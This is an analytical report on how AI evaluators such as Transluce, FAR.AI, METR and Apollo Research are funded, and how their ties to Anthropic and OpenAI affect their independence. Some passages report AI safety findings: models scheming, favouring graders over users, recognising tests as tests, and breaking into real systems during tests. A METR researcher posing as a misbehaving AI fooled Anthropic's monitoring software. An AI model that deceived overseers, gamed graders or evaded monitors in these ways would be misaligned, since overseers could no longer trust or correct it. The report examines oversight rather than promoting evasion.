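Anthropic's share price also affects what its employees can give. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and its shares fell from $97.17 at the end of their first day to $87.64 two trading days later (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The value of a gift of 10,000 shares would have fallen from about $972,000 to $876,000. Transluce's revenue therefore depends partly on the share price of a company whose shares it refuses to own. But any one finding would have a tiny effect on revenue through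 the share price. If a report lowered Anthropic's value by 1% and employees gave the same number of shares as before, Transluce's revenue would fall by about 0.3%. The donors' opinion of Transluce matters far more to its finances.

Donors can also shape the field by choosing whom to support. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* predicted in March 2026 that nonprofits whose work makes Anthropic look responsible could receive a large influx of cash, and that PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, was unlikely to get much. After a few years of such giving, the largest evaluators might be those whose outlook Anthropic's employees already shared. A ban on editorial control would not prevent this, because it could happen without anyone softening a finding.

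Defenders of these gifts can reply that all donors choose causes they believe in, and that lab employees are unusually good judges of this work. Ethan Perez of Anthropic and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind both recommended Transluce in comments on its fundraising page, and Nanda gave detailed technical reasons. Their expertise is real, but donors' choice of whom to fund still looks like a bigger danger than the risk of angering a donor. Other researchers can at least challenge a report that is too easy on a lab, but an organization that never found funding has no reports for them to examine.

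The sums are about to grow. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its share-donation programme, and Canelakes cites an estimate that they have pledged $23 billion in stock, which the company would match with roughly $53 billion more in shares. A thousandth of the combined total would give AI evaluators $76 million, about seven times Transluce's fundraising target. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Gifts made then would fall in the fiscal year ending that December, and Transluce has set no deadline for publishing its yearly figures, so outsiders may not learn how dependent it has become on such gifts until 2028.

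Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, an outside organization that reviews the company's risk reports may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its revenue, reputation and success should not "depend entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies continuing to work with it. The policy does not mention donations from employees. Transformer reported that Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of the policy's February 2026 version, has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations to potential reviewers. Transluce would probably qualify as a reviewer, but so might an evaluator that drew 90% of its revenue from Anthropic's staff, since their donations do not formally depend on its working with Anthropic.

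### Who counts as a developer employee

In Transluce's yearly figures, a "developer employee" is someone who worked for an AI developer when they made the gift. This includes a new hire who owns no shares but leaves out someone who left Anthropic last month with $50 million in shares. Such donors do exist. In February 2026, Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion in shares, according to Transformer. Donors' shareholdings probably matter more for independence than their current employer does. The 32% is therefore a minimum estimate of the money tied to Anthropic's success.

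With a donor-advised fund, a donor puts shares or cash into an account at a charity, takes the tax deduction, and later recommends which nonprofits should receive the money. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that Anthropic works with providers of such accounts. An employee could fund an account today, leave in 2028 and recommend a grant to Transluce in 2029. The grant would probably not count as a developer employee's, because the definition refers to when the person "contributed funding to Transluce".

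Anthropic's matching shares are harder to classify. The company adds three shares for each one that a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for each that a newer employee pledges. If a longer-serving employee's $1 million and the $3 million match both ended up at Transluce, three quarters of the money would have originally come from Anthropic. The policy does not settle whether that $3 million would be a gift from an employee's personal holdings or revenue from an AI developer. Counting all $4 million as the employee's would let Transluce keep reporting that it received nothing from the companies.

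Transluce treats a foundation or other affiliated organization as a developer if substantially the same people govern it and the lab, and gives the OpenAI Foundation as an example. The definition almost certainly covers the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund too. Anthropic set up the fund as a wholly owned company in October 2026 and gave it 5% of Anthropic's shares, worth about $74 billion a month later. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions large donations to traditional nonprofits as one possible use of the fund. An independent foundation that holds lab shares would not count, because the lab does not govern it.

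Transluce could close most of these gaps by asking large donors whether they, or the foundation they run, hold a substantial stake in a lab, though some would dislike the question. An advantage of the existing definition is that Transluce can usually check whether a person meets it by looking up where they work.

### FAR.AI's 10% cap

FAR.AI incorporated in October 2022 and does technical research on AI safety, including interpretability. One of its researchers co-wrote the survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) with people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Decode Research. FAR.AI also consults for companies that build frontier models.

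FAR.AI limits revenue from for-profit AI developers, and from charities acting on their behalf, to 10% of its annual revenue, according to its page *We are committed to transparency*. The cap is fairly new. In an earlier version of the page, titled *Financials and Transparency*, FAR.AI still promised a tax form for mid-2024 and included no consulting policy.

If L is revenue from developers and N is revenue from everyone else, the cap requires

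L ≤ 0.1 × (N + L), or L ≤ N ÷ 9

With $9 million from other sources, FAR.AI could take up to $1 million from labs. The cap applies to all labs combined, so losing any one of them would cut FAR.AI's revenue by at most a tenth. In DeAngelo's terms, the cap limits V, the value of the future business that an auditor risks by reporting bad news.

The cap hurts FAR.AI most in a bad year. If a foundation withdraws and N falls from $9 million to $4.5 million, FAR.AI may take only $500,000 from labs, so it has to give up half its lab income when it most needs the money. But a cap that relaxed in hard times would fail when FAR.AI was most tempted to please a client.

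FAR.AI applies the cap to companies and their charities, and does not mention gifts from lab employees. In March, Transformer listed it among nonprofits with no published conflict-of-interest policy on such donations. Transluce received 38% of its 2025 revenue from lab employees and counts this as lab money. Under FAR.AI's wording, none of it would count, and Transluce would appear not to depend on lab money at all. FAR.AI may receive little from lab employees, but outsiders cannot tell from its policy. FAR.AI promises to disclose the fraction of its revenue that comes from consulting work for commercial developers, but gives no figure alongside the promise.

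FAR.AI charges these developers market rates where practical, so that its donors do not subsidize private companies. Transluce chose to work at OpenAI without payment because of the opposite concern, that a fee could compromise its independence. A lab that wants private advice should pay for it, and a fee under a 10% cap can do only limited harm. When the public is supposed to rely on the findings, subsidizing the lab seems justified because the evaluator then has no fee to lose.

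Along with the cap, FAR.AI has the right to publish insights from its consulting that reveal no confidential information, and it says it has turned down contracts that would have restricted its rights. It may withhold information to prevent a clear safety harm, for example when a developer has not yet fixed a vulnerability, but not to protect a company from its competitors.

Non-disclosure agreements weaken this right considerably. FAR.AI says it often cannot comment publicly on its consulting, including its tests of unreleased models, but it promises never to sign an agreement that would jeopardize its freedom to comment on public models. If it finds a dangerous behaviour before release and the lab releases the model anyway, FAR.AI can test the public version and publish the results. But if it found the problem by reading the model's activations, it cannot repeat the analysis without internal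 access, and the original evidence may remain confidential.

### Decode Research and Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia is an open-source website where anyone can look up the features inside a model, turn them up or down and trace some of the steps behind an answer. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created it, and Decode Research builds and operates it. According to Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use*, its fiscal sponsor is Ashgro Inc. A fiscal sponsor is an established organization that receives and administers money for a project.

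Neuronpedia lists Anthropic among its supporters, along with Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund and others. It does not specify the amount or type of Anthropic's support, which may have been money, computing power or something else.

In May 2025, Anthropic released open-source tools for tracing how a model arrives at an output. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme led the project in collaboration with Decode Research, and Neuronpedia hosted the interface. Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, describes this as the site's first collaboration with Anthropic and announces others in January and May 2026. The May 2026 project added natural language autoencoders, Anthropic's method for translating activations into English, to the site. Google DeepMind also collaborated with Neuronpedia in January 2026.

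Five of the nine releases featured in Neuronpedia's catalogue come from Anthropic or its fellows, and two come from Google DeepMind. This may just be because they publish the most useful tools. But students and small teams often start with whatever is easiest to use, so a lab that helps build the field's shared software can influence which methods the field adopts.

That is a different problem from a compromised audit. The models in Neuronpedia's catalogue, such as Gemma, Llama and Olmo, have public weights, so other researchers can check its results. The catalogue does not include Claude, and Anthropic's undisclosed support would matter more if Decode Research began assessing that model.

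Decode Research also shows how a lab employee can direct money without necessarily giving any. It applied for a computing grant on the funding platform Manifund, and in a comment Nanda reported suggesting the application and expecting to fund at least part of it. It is unclear from the comment whose money this would be. Under Transluce's definition, a personal gift from Nanda would count as developer employees' money, but a grant that Nanda recommended and someone else paid for would not, even though a Google DeepMind employee would have picked the recipient in both cases.

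### One gift under three rules

Suppose a nonprofit evaluator receives $9 million a year from people and foundations with no connection to a lab, and someone offers it another $1 million a year. The table applies three rules to this offer: Transluce's disclosure rule, FAR.AI's cap, and the refusal rule of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer. Tarbell does not accept contributions from frontier AI companies and does not currently accept personal donations from their employees.

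| Rule | Donor works at Anthropic | Donor left Anthropic last month | Anthropic is the donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure (Transluce) | Accept, and report 10% of revenue from Anthropic employees | Accept, with nothing to add to the yearly figures | Accept, and report 10% of revenue from AI developers |
| Cap (FAR.AI) | Accept, without counting it towards the cap | Accept, without counting it towards the cap | Accept, which uses up the whole cap |
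| Refusal (Tarbell) | Refuse | Accept, going by the wording | Refuse |

All three rules let the former employee's money through, although that donor may own more of Anthropic than the current employee does.

If the employee's gift comes with a three-for-one match, the offer totals $4 million. A nonprofit that discloses lab money without limiting it could accept the full amount, and 31% of its revenue would then come from Anthropic and its staff. A nonprofit with FAR.AI's cap could keep the employee's $1 million, but if it treated the match as Anthropic's money, it could accept only about $1.1 million of the $3 million match. A nonprofit that refuses such money would take none of it.

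After disclosing the original gift, the evaluator could still lose $1 million a year by offending the donor. Readers know to be cautious, but not how much to discount its reports. Refusing the money removes the incentive but costs the evaluator a tenth of its potential budget. It would also push evaluators towards other large funders of AI safety, some of which own lab shares, so the evaluator might replace a disclosed tie with one that readers can't see.

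For an organization that audits labs, a cap that counted each lab's money together with its employees' gifts would be better than disclosure alone, but it would be expensive. If Transluce had limited Anthropic-linked money to 10% of its revenue in 2025, it would have had to decline about three quarters of what Anthropic's employees gave, reducing its revenue by about 24%.

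## METR: no fees from labs, but free access and donors with lab shares

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do and whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It relies mostly on models' behaviour, their written reasoning and information from lab staff. Although it is not an interpretability organization, it is the best-documented attempt to assess labs without taking their fees. METR refuses money from labs and their employees, but it uses labs' models for free and gets some of its donations from people who have invested in Anthropic. In 2026 it published at least seven assessments that covered Anthropic, so outsiders can compare its conduct with these ties.

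### What METR accepts and refuses

Donations pay for nearly all of METR's work, and a contract with the European AI Office supplies a small part of its income. METR states on its *About* page that it has not accepted funding from AI companies. METR's *Why donate?* also rules out gifts "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". This rule is stricter than Transluce's definition of employees' money because it covers grants that a lab employee arranges but someone else funds. Neither covers gifts from former employees who still own lab shares.

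METR has high costs to cover without lab fees. Its founder, posting as elizabethbarnes, has explained that it must compete with frontier labs for the staff it needs. For 2026 it sought about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

Labs give METR what it calls "significant free tokens", a form of compute credits. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that an evaluator that refuses cash but accepts millions of dollars' worth of tokens is not independent, because tokens are the main thing labs sell. METR's *About* page doesn't give the tokens' dollar value. If 35 people each used $200 worth a day for 250 working days, that would total $1.75 million, more than a tenth of a $15 million budget.

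METR uses the tokens for "evaluations, research, and engineering", and these uses tie it to the labs in different ways. An evaluator has to run Claude to test it, so giving it free tokens for that is like a company letting its auditor into the warehouse. Tokens that METR's engineers use to write their own software are a gift, since METR would otherwise have to buy them. METR could end that tie by paying the list price for those tokens, or at least publish what each lab's tokens are worth. Access to unreleased models is a bigger problem, because METR cannot buy it anywhere.

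METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose the rest in its reports. Its policy, as Bak-Coleman quotes it, requires METR to record the full details of any potential conflict among the staff working on a risk assessment, and their contributions. METR must then ask whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would have "materially less trust" in the result if METR published all of this.

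The SEC's general standard for auditors also relies on a reasonable outsider's judgment, but the SEC can overrule an accounting firm's opinion of its own independence and bans some ties outright, while METR applies its test to itself. The quoted question is about staff, so METR could answer it honestly without considering who pays their salaries. Bak-Coleman asks the same question about the funders and doubts that METR would pass.

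Friendships with lab staff are harder to cover in a policy. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre, Constellation, that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant in a similar position would probably have to step aside. Moore and colleagues tested only the effect of a few minutes' acquaintance, so their study is weak evidence about the effect of a ten-year friendship. METR's disclosure would be more useful if each report stated whether its authors had such ties to the lab in question.

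### From Anthropic shares to an evaluator's budget

The most disputed tie runs through the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to METR's critics, it works like this:

1. Moskovitz invests in Anthropic.
2. He transfers the shares to Good Ventures, a foundation he set up with his wife, Cari Tuna. If Anthropic's value rises, the foundation has more to give away.
3. Good Ventures pays for grants recommended by Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy.
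4. Coefficient Giving funds some research groups directly, including Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. It also funds organizations that make grants of their own.

According to Gyges, Coefficient Giving funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and that programme gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to end up at METR, but admits having no proof. Coefficient Giving had also funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR split off, though Gyges thinks METR has since mostly ended that connection.

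METR's list of supporters does not include Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving, but they may still have given money, since the list ends with "many others" and also omits RAND. The list does include Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, who has invested in Anthropic, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for wealthy donors to make. One of these donors is Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* records a 2025 grant from Tallinn of $120,000 plus up to $428,000 in matching funds.

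The list does not include the amount of each donation, so it does not show what share of METR's money comes from Good Ventures. As a rough guide to scale, Tallinn's grant would cover less than 4% of a $15 million budget. The RAND money would cover two thirds of that budget for one year, or about a fifth of it each year if METR spread the money over three years. A funder that supplied a fifth of the budget, even through an intermediary, would matter to METR.

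### Checking Kevin Bass's figures

In September 2026 Kevin Bass, posting on X as kevinnbass (2026), alleged that METR cannot assess Anthropic independently because it depends financially on Anthropic's success. He wrote that Good Ventures owned more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock, up from $500 million early in 2025, and that the stock made up most of its portfolio. He called for Congress to investigate.

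No reliable source confirms Bass's figure of $7.7 billion, but it can be checked against Anthropic's valuations. The funding round of March 2025 valued the company at $61.5 billion, so $500 million would have bought about 0.81% of it. By May 2026 Anthropic was worth $965 billion, including $65 billion of new investment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Raises at $965 Billion Valuation, Eclipsing OpenAI* (2026). Bass's figure is 0.80% of that, so he seems to have multiplied the original $500 million by the growth in Anthropic's valuation. That makes his estimate somewhat too high for that date, because the new shares made up 6.7% of the company. Unless Good Ventures bought more, its stake would have shrunk to 0.76% at most, worth $7.3 billion, and other rounds in between would have reduced it further. If the original $500 million is right, though, the stake was certainly worth billions,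 and the rise in Anthropic's value since May could have taken it to around $11 billion.

Bass's claim about the portfolio is harder to check. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* lists total assets of $7.94 billion for 2024, before most of the growth in Anthropic's value, and does not list the Anthropic shares separately. If the foundation's other assets had stayed the same, adding $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock would have made that stock about half of the total, so Bass's "majority" is possible but far from established.

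Bass also wrote, wrongly, that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". Anthropic pays METR nothing, and a foundation that owns less than 1% of Anthropic's shares does not act on Anthropic's behalf. The size of the stake also does not show how much of the money reaches METR.

His argument also depends on METR's findings affecting its funding, and the effect through share prices is small, as it is for Transluce. Suppose a damning report cut Anthropic's value by 1%. A $7.3 billion stake would lose $73 million. If Good Ventures gives away 5% of its assets each year, its annual giving would fall by $3.7 million, or about 1% of what it spent in 2024. It would spread that cut over all its causes, so METR would barely notice the difference. A report that helped cause Anthropic's collapse would have a much larger effect, but METR has never published anything close to that.

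The people who decide on grants are a more likely source of pressure. They may believe that Anthropic's success is good for the world, because they prefer it to its rivals and because its shares pay for their other work. Without threatening METR, they could find another project more promising when METR's grant came up for renewal.

An evaluator could borrow the 20% threshold that Rule 2-01 sets for undiversified funds and treat money from any foundation with 20% or more of its assets in one lab as money from that lab. By Bass's figures, Good Ventures would be well over the threshold, and METR would have to refuse its grants or count them towards a cap. The foundation could also solve the problem itself by selling Anthropic shares, which is easier now that they trade publicly.

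### The Anthropic founders' pledge

A much larger sum may soon follow a similar route. Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to Fortune's October 2026 article on the company's share structure. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic’s seven cofounders each see net worth more than double to $16.6B* (2026) reports that Forbes estimated in May that each founder's stake was worth about $16.6 billion. At that value, the seven stakes totaled about $116 billion, and the pledges covered about $93 billion.

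If the founders put all of this into foundations that gave away 5% a year, those foundations would distribute more than $4.6 billion annually, about twelve times what Good Ventures spent in 2024. Half a percent of that would be $23 million, more than METR sought for its three main lines of work in 2026. The founders have not said they will fund evaluators, but several have worked on AI safety for years and will probably want to.

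METR's rule would stop it from taking a personal gift from a founder who still works at Anthropic. The rule is less clear about a foundation that a founder has funded but whose staff, not the founder, choose the grants. A founder who retired could give to METR directly. If a founder's foundation gave $100 million to an intermediary, METR might receive some of it, as it received the RAND money.

Refusing all money from donors with lab shares would not fully protect METR's position either, because an evaluator that accepted it could offer higher salaries and hire away METR's staff. METR could at least decide how it will treat a foundation funded by a lab founder's shares before one offers it a grant.

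### The critics' case and the replies

Bak-Coleman focuses on the overall pattern more than on any one payment. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move between all three. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell, the charity were called "Carboniferous Giving" and the evaluators "Cleaner Futures". He doubts that placing a nonprofit between a company's investors and its evaluator removes the investors' influence. He also points out that METR and Transluce are connected, because Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce.

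Holden Karnofsky's career illustrates Bak-Coleman's point. Karnofsky once ran Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of its seven founders. He also co-wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the company's first report on the risk of its models sabotaging people's work. METR wrote the independent review, so its reviewers were judging the work of someone who used to lead a funder of METR's predecessor. This connection is no reason to think they went easy on him, but most auditors would have had to explain it to a regulator.

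Bak-Coleman expects people to reply that some donors can no longer profit from their lab shares because they have moved them into charitable vehicles, and that some former lab employees have sold theirs. He answers that he is criticizing the structure, and that public perception matters as much as anyone's intentions. His oil comparison is unfair in one respect, because it suggests that the companies fund the charity, whereas Moskovitz is an outside investor who also gives to many causes unrelated to AI. But the replies he anticipates are weaker than they look, because a foundation that receives a donor's shares still has more to spend if the lab prospers, even though the donor gives up personal profit.

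METR's defence is that it refuses the labs' money, discloses its conflicts and stands by its conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets criteria that partly support METR. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially or operationally, but the criteria don't cover shares held by an evaluator's donors. METR probably meets the financial criterion, but it is doubtful that it meets the operational one, because six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with Anthropic's equipment, and METR needs Anthropic's permission to stay there.

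Bass's version of the criticism, unlike Bak-Coleman's, is flawed because it lets nothing METR writes count in METR's favour. Bass argues that METR is not in a position to hurt Anthropic, and also that alarming statements about AI help Anthropic by creating demand for regulation. Bass can then dismiss both reassuring and alarming reports as serving Anthropic. But it is hard to see how Anthropic gains when METR reports that the company miscounted a survey or reasoned badly about its own data.

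### METR's 2026 assessments of Anthropic

METR has published several findings of that kind. In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but called several of the supporting claims weak. Its main objection was that the model might have recognized Anthropic's tests as tests. METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

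METR's May 2026 review was harsher. Anthropic had argued in a report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, based partly on a survey of its own staff. METR wrote that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The survey's sample was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence, but it agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had reported the model automating a whole field.

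In both cases Anthropic planned to revise the public report, and METR told readers to consult its review of the original. That was a good decision because a reader who saw only the revised review would not have known how weak the first version was.

METR also tested Anthropic's security from the inside. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a METR researcher spent several weeks at Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitoring software "with modest effort". The software would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it had also been reading the researcher's notes, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

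Outside scrutiny can help before an evaluator has written anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests, and found three. While gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic's staff noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth case in it.

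The two assessments of November 5 were the most ambitious. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much faster the company was improving its models. Most of the team settled on about twice the earlier pace, though 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

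Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version that METR read, Anthropic was less certain, giving a central estimate just under two and adding that the figure might plausibly be above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A company would not normally want an outsider to publish the difference between its public and private statements.

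Yet these findings may not have hurt Anthropic much. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Some investors may have been pleased to read, in the month that Anthropic went public, that its research had doubled in speed. The May review was probably less welcome, because it criticized the quality of Anthropic's work and contained nothing an investor would like.

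### Who controlled the text

METR's freedom to publish varied from one assessment to the next.

| Published in 2026 | Assessment | Anthropic's rights |
|---|---|---|
| May 19 | Report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Could leave silently or redact its non-public information, but could not block the report |
| September 1 | Summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1 | Could review and edit the text, which METR then approved |
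| October 20 | Review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report | Could veto or redact the review |
| November 5 | Both assessments of AI research | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose this and whether its findings depended on it |

The October review came out after Anthropic had announced better terms, but METR had agreed to the work earlier. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto publication under the new terms, though it keeps the right to redact. METR's early tests of GPT-4 and Claude were more restricted, since it did them under non-disclosure agreements. In *Clarifying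 METR's auditing role*, it asked people not to call those tests audits.

In November, Anthropic used its redaction right to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the pace of research, saying that the details could help other developers go faster. This may well be true, but McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". METR had its best access for this assessment, but its independence also mattered most here because outsiders could verify so little of the work.

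The best evidence that access can influence METR is its own *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which METR explained that its work relies on strong relationships with companies and that this had affected some of its decisions. METR let any lab withdraw without readers finding out, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main question. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the labs.

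Leaving out a claim one cannot defend is ordinary caution, but METR was deciding what was defensible and relevant while hoping to be invited back. Moore and colleagues found that people bias this kind of judgement without noticing. Letting labs withdraw without disclosure could distort the record more. If a lab could withdraw after learning that its results looked bad, readers would see only the assessments that labs were willing to complete. All four labs stayed in this time, but readers of a future report covering three labs would not know whether a fourth had withdrawn.

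### What the criticism of Anthropic proves

METR's critical reviews are evidence of independence. Anthropic gave METR more access in October, after the reviews of March and May, so criticism does not seem to have reduced METR's chance of being invited back. In DeAngelo's terms, METR had less to gain by staying silent than its critics assume.

How strongly a critical review suggests that METR is independent depends on how likely a compromised evaluator would be to write one. Suppose, with invented figures, that an independent evaluator would criticize a weak report 80% of the time and a compromised one 40% of the time. A reader who initially saw a 50% chance that METR was independent should raise it to 67% after one critical review. Further critical reviews would add less evidence than the first, because the same people wrote several of them for the same company.

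Agreement on the main conclusion is even less informative. In the March and May reviews, and again in November, METR criticized Anthropic's reasoning but accepted that the risk of catastrophe was low. If the risk really was low, an honest evaluator and a compromised one would both have said so. An evaluator that wanted to keep its access could also criticize a company's methods freely, since that does the company little harm and makes the evaluator look tough.

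The record therefore counts against Bass's claim that METR cannot criticize Anthropic. It doesn't show what METR would do if it believed a model was too dangerous to release and Anthropic disagreed, with billions of dollars at stake. Anthropic could test METR's independence without such a dispute by showing the redacted evidence to a second evaluator that doesn't depend on Anthropic for access and has no donors with Anthropic shares. Anthropic would then let that evaluator publish whether it agrees with METR.

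## Apollo Research: joint research, products and assessment of the same lab

Unlike METR, which takes no fees from labs and has no product to sell, Apollo Research asks labs to pay for its work, sells monitoring software and publishes research with OpenAI's staff. Apollo mainly studies scheming, in which an AI model covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Since November 2026 it has also been assessing OpenAI from the inside, including whether OpenAI's training gives models an incentive to work against their developers. Apollo knows that training unusually well because it has studied it with OpenAI, but this joint work also gives Apollo a stake in the answer.

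### From nonprofit to company

Apollo started in 2023 as a nonprofit project under a fiscal sponsor. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was an early backer, according to its *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*, so Apollo began with some of the same indirect ties to Anthropic that critics see at METR. Apollo worked on interpretability and on tests of models' behaviour, according to its *18-month update* (2024).

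On January 20, 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, because a nonprofit would struggle to meet the growing demand for its work. The new company bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuation firm. It expected philanthropy to keep paying for part of its research and policy work. To build products, it raised a seed round of undisclosed size from the venture firm 50Y and nine other investors. None of the investors was a lab, but one of them, Juniper Ventures, has also invested in Goodfire, which, like Apollo, is one of the four organizations now assessing OpenAI.

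Apollo now has shareholders who could make money by selling it to a lab, and OpenAI's interest in Goodfire shows that labs consider such purchases. Apollo's main protection is its "mission seats", the third seat on its board and, once the board is large enough, the sixth. The directors who hold them must be independent of Apollo and its funders, and are allowed to put the mission ahead of other considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has publicly criticized OpenAI, holds the first. But mission directors have only a third of the votes on a board of three or six, so the other directors could outvote them on a sale unless the mission directors also have a veto, which Apollo did not mention.

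### What Apollo charges labs

In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research says it generally asks the organizations it works for to pay a fair market price. It refuses payment that depends on the outcome, and it refuses separate grants or investments from any organization it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone with a financial interest in a lab must stay out of that lab's evaluation.

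The ban on investments by evaluated organizations is stricter than anything Goodfire has announced, and would have ruled out a stake like Anthropic's in Goodfire. It applies only to those organizations, so an investor that owned shares in a lab could still invest in Apollo.

Charging for evaluations reduces an evaluator's need for donors whose wealth depends on a lab, and a lab that pays the full price isn't doing the evaluator a favour. The danger is that too much of the income may come from one lab. Apollo Research says it ran evaluations for all the major labs in 2025, but its conflict policy gives no sums and has no equivalent of FAR.AI's 10% cap, so readers can't tell from it how much of Apollo's revenue depends on OpenAI.

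### Watcher

Apollo's product is Watcher, a program that supervises AI agents as they write and run code. Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring* describes how Watcher compares each action with the user's request and blocks risky ones, such as an unrequested change to a live system, before they run. Watcher then reviews whole sessions for incidents like data sent to the wrong place. Apollo introduced it in February 2026 with the networking company Tailscale. By Apollo's own figures in *Announcing Watcher Live*, the program catches 93% of serious failures, raises false alarms on fewer than 1% of harmless actions, and adds 3–5% to the cost of running an agent. Apollo offers a free version and a paid one for large organizations.

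Apollo Research describes its customers as multinational firms and fast-growing companies that build agents, whose agents process trillions of tokens a month under Watcher. It does not name a frontier lab among them. When Apollo became a company, however, it planned to sell first to businesses "at the frontier of AI agent development or usage", which could include the labs.

Watcher's success depends heavily on labs, even if they don't buy it. It works out of the box with two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and would suffer if either company made its agent harder for outside software to supervise. Both companies also offer their own monitors that do much the same job, and Apollo has tested them. In July 2026, Apollo Research published lessons from attacking auto mode, which decides whether Claude Code may take its next action. In September, it tested a monitor for OpenAI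 and helped fix it.

Apollo was therefore improving its suppliers' products while selling a competing one. A company in that position might go easy on a lab whose cooperation it needs, or be too hard on a rival monitor. It also gains customers when people believe that coding agents are dangerous. The announcement of Watcher in Apollo Research's *All Monitoring Papers* warns of agents "strategically lying to their users", which may be true. These commercial interests do not all favour leniency, and an outsider can't tell which is strongest.

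### Joint research with OpenAI

Apollo first worked with OpenAI as an outside tester. It examined the o1 model before its release in 2024 and published its own paper on the results. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades labs on safety, that it had given Apollo and other testers early versions of o3.

Apollo and OpenAI then expanded their relationship to include joint research. In September 2025 they reported behaviour consistent with scheming in frontier models from several developers and described an early training method for reducing it. In July 2026 they reported that as reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues, models can increasingly favour what they think their grader wants over what users or OpenAI's leaders want. Another joint study showed how a model's awareness of tests and oversight affects its behaviour.

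Apollo never stopped testing models. Its *Scheming research* lists an assessment of GPT-5.6 for deception and sabotage dated July 9, 2026, the same month as the reward study. On December 3, seventeen days after OpenAI announced the embedded assessments, Apollo published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Apollo's staff were therefore writing papers with OpenAI's researchers while Apollo was assessing their work.

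### Where Apollo would be reviewing its own work

Self-review can occur without a financial tie. Suppose a consultant helps a factory design a safety valve and later returns to certify the factory. If the valve is faulty, the consultant may overlook the fault again, and reporting it would mean admitting a mistake.

Apollo can test OpenAI's models repeatedly without reviewing its own work, just as financial auditors can examine a client's controls every year because they did not build them. Its tests of o1, o3 and GPT-5.6 are therefore no obstacle to testing the next model. Self-review becomes a problem where Apollo helped to make something that OpenAI now relies on.

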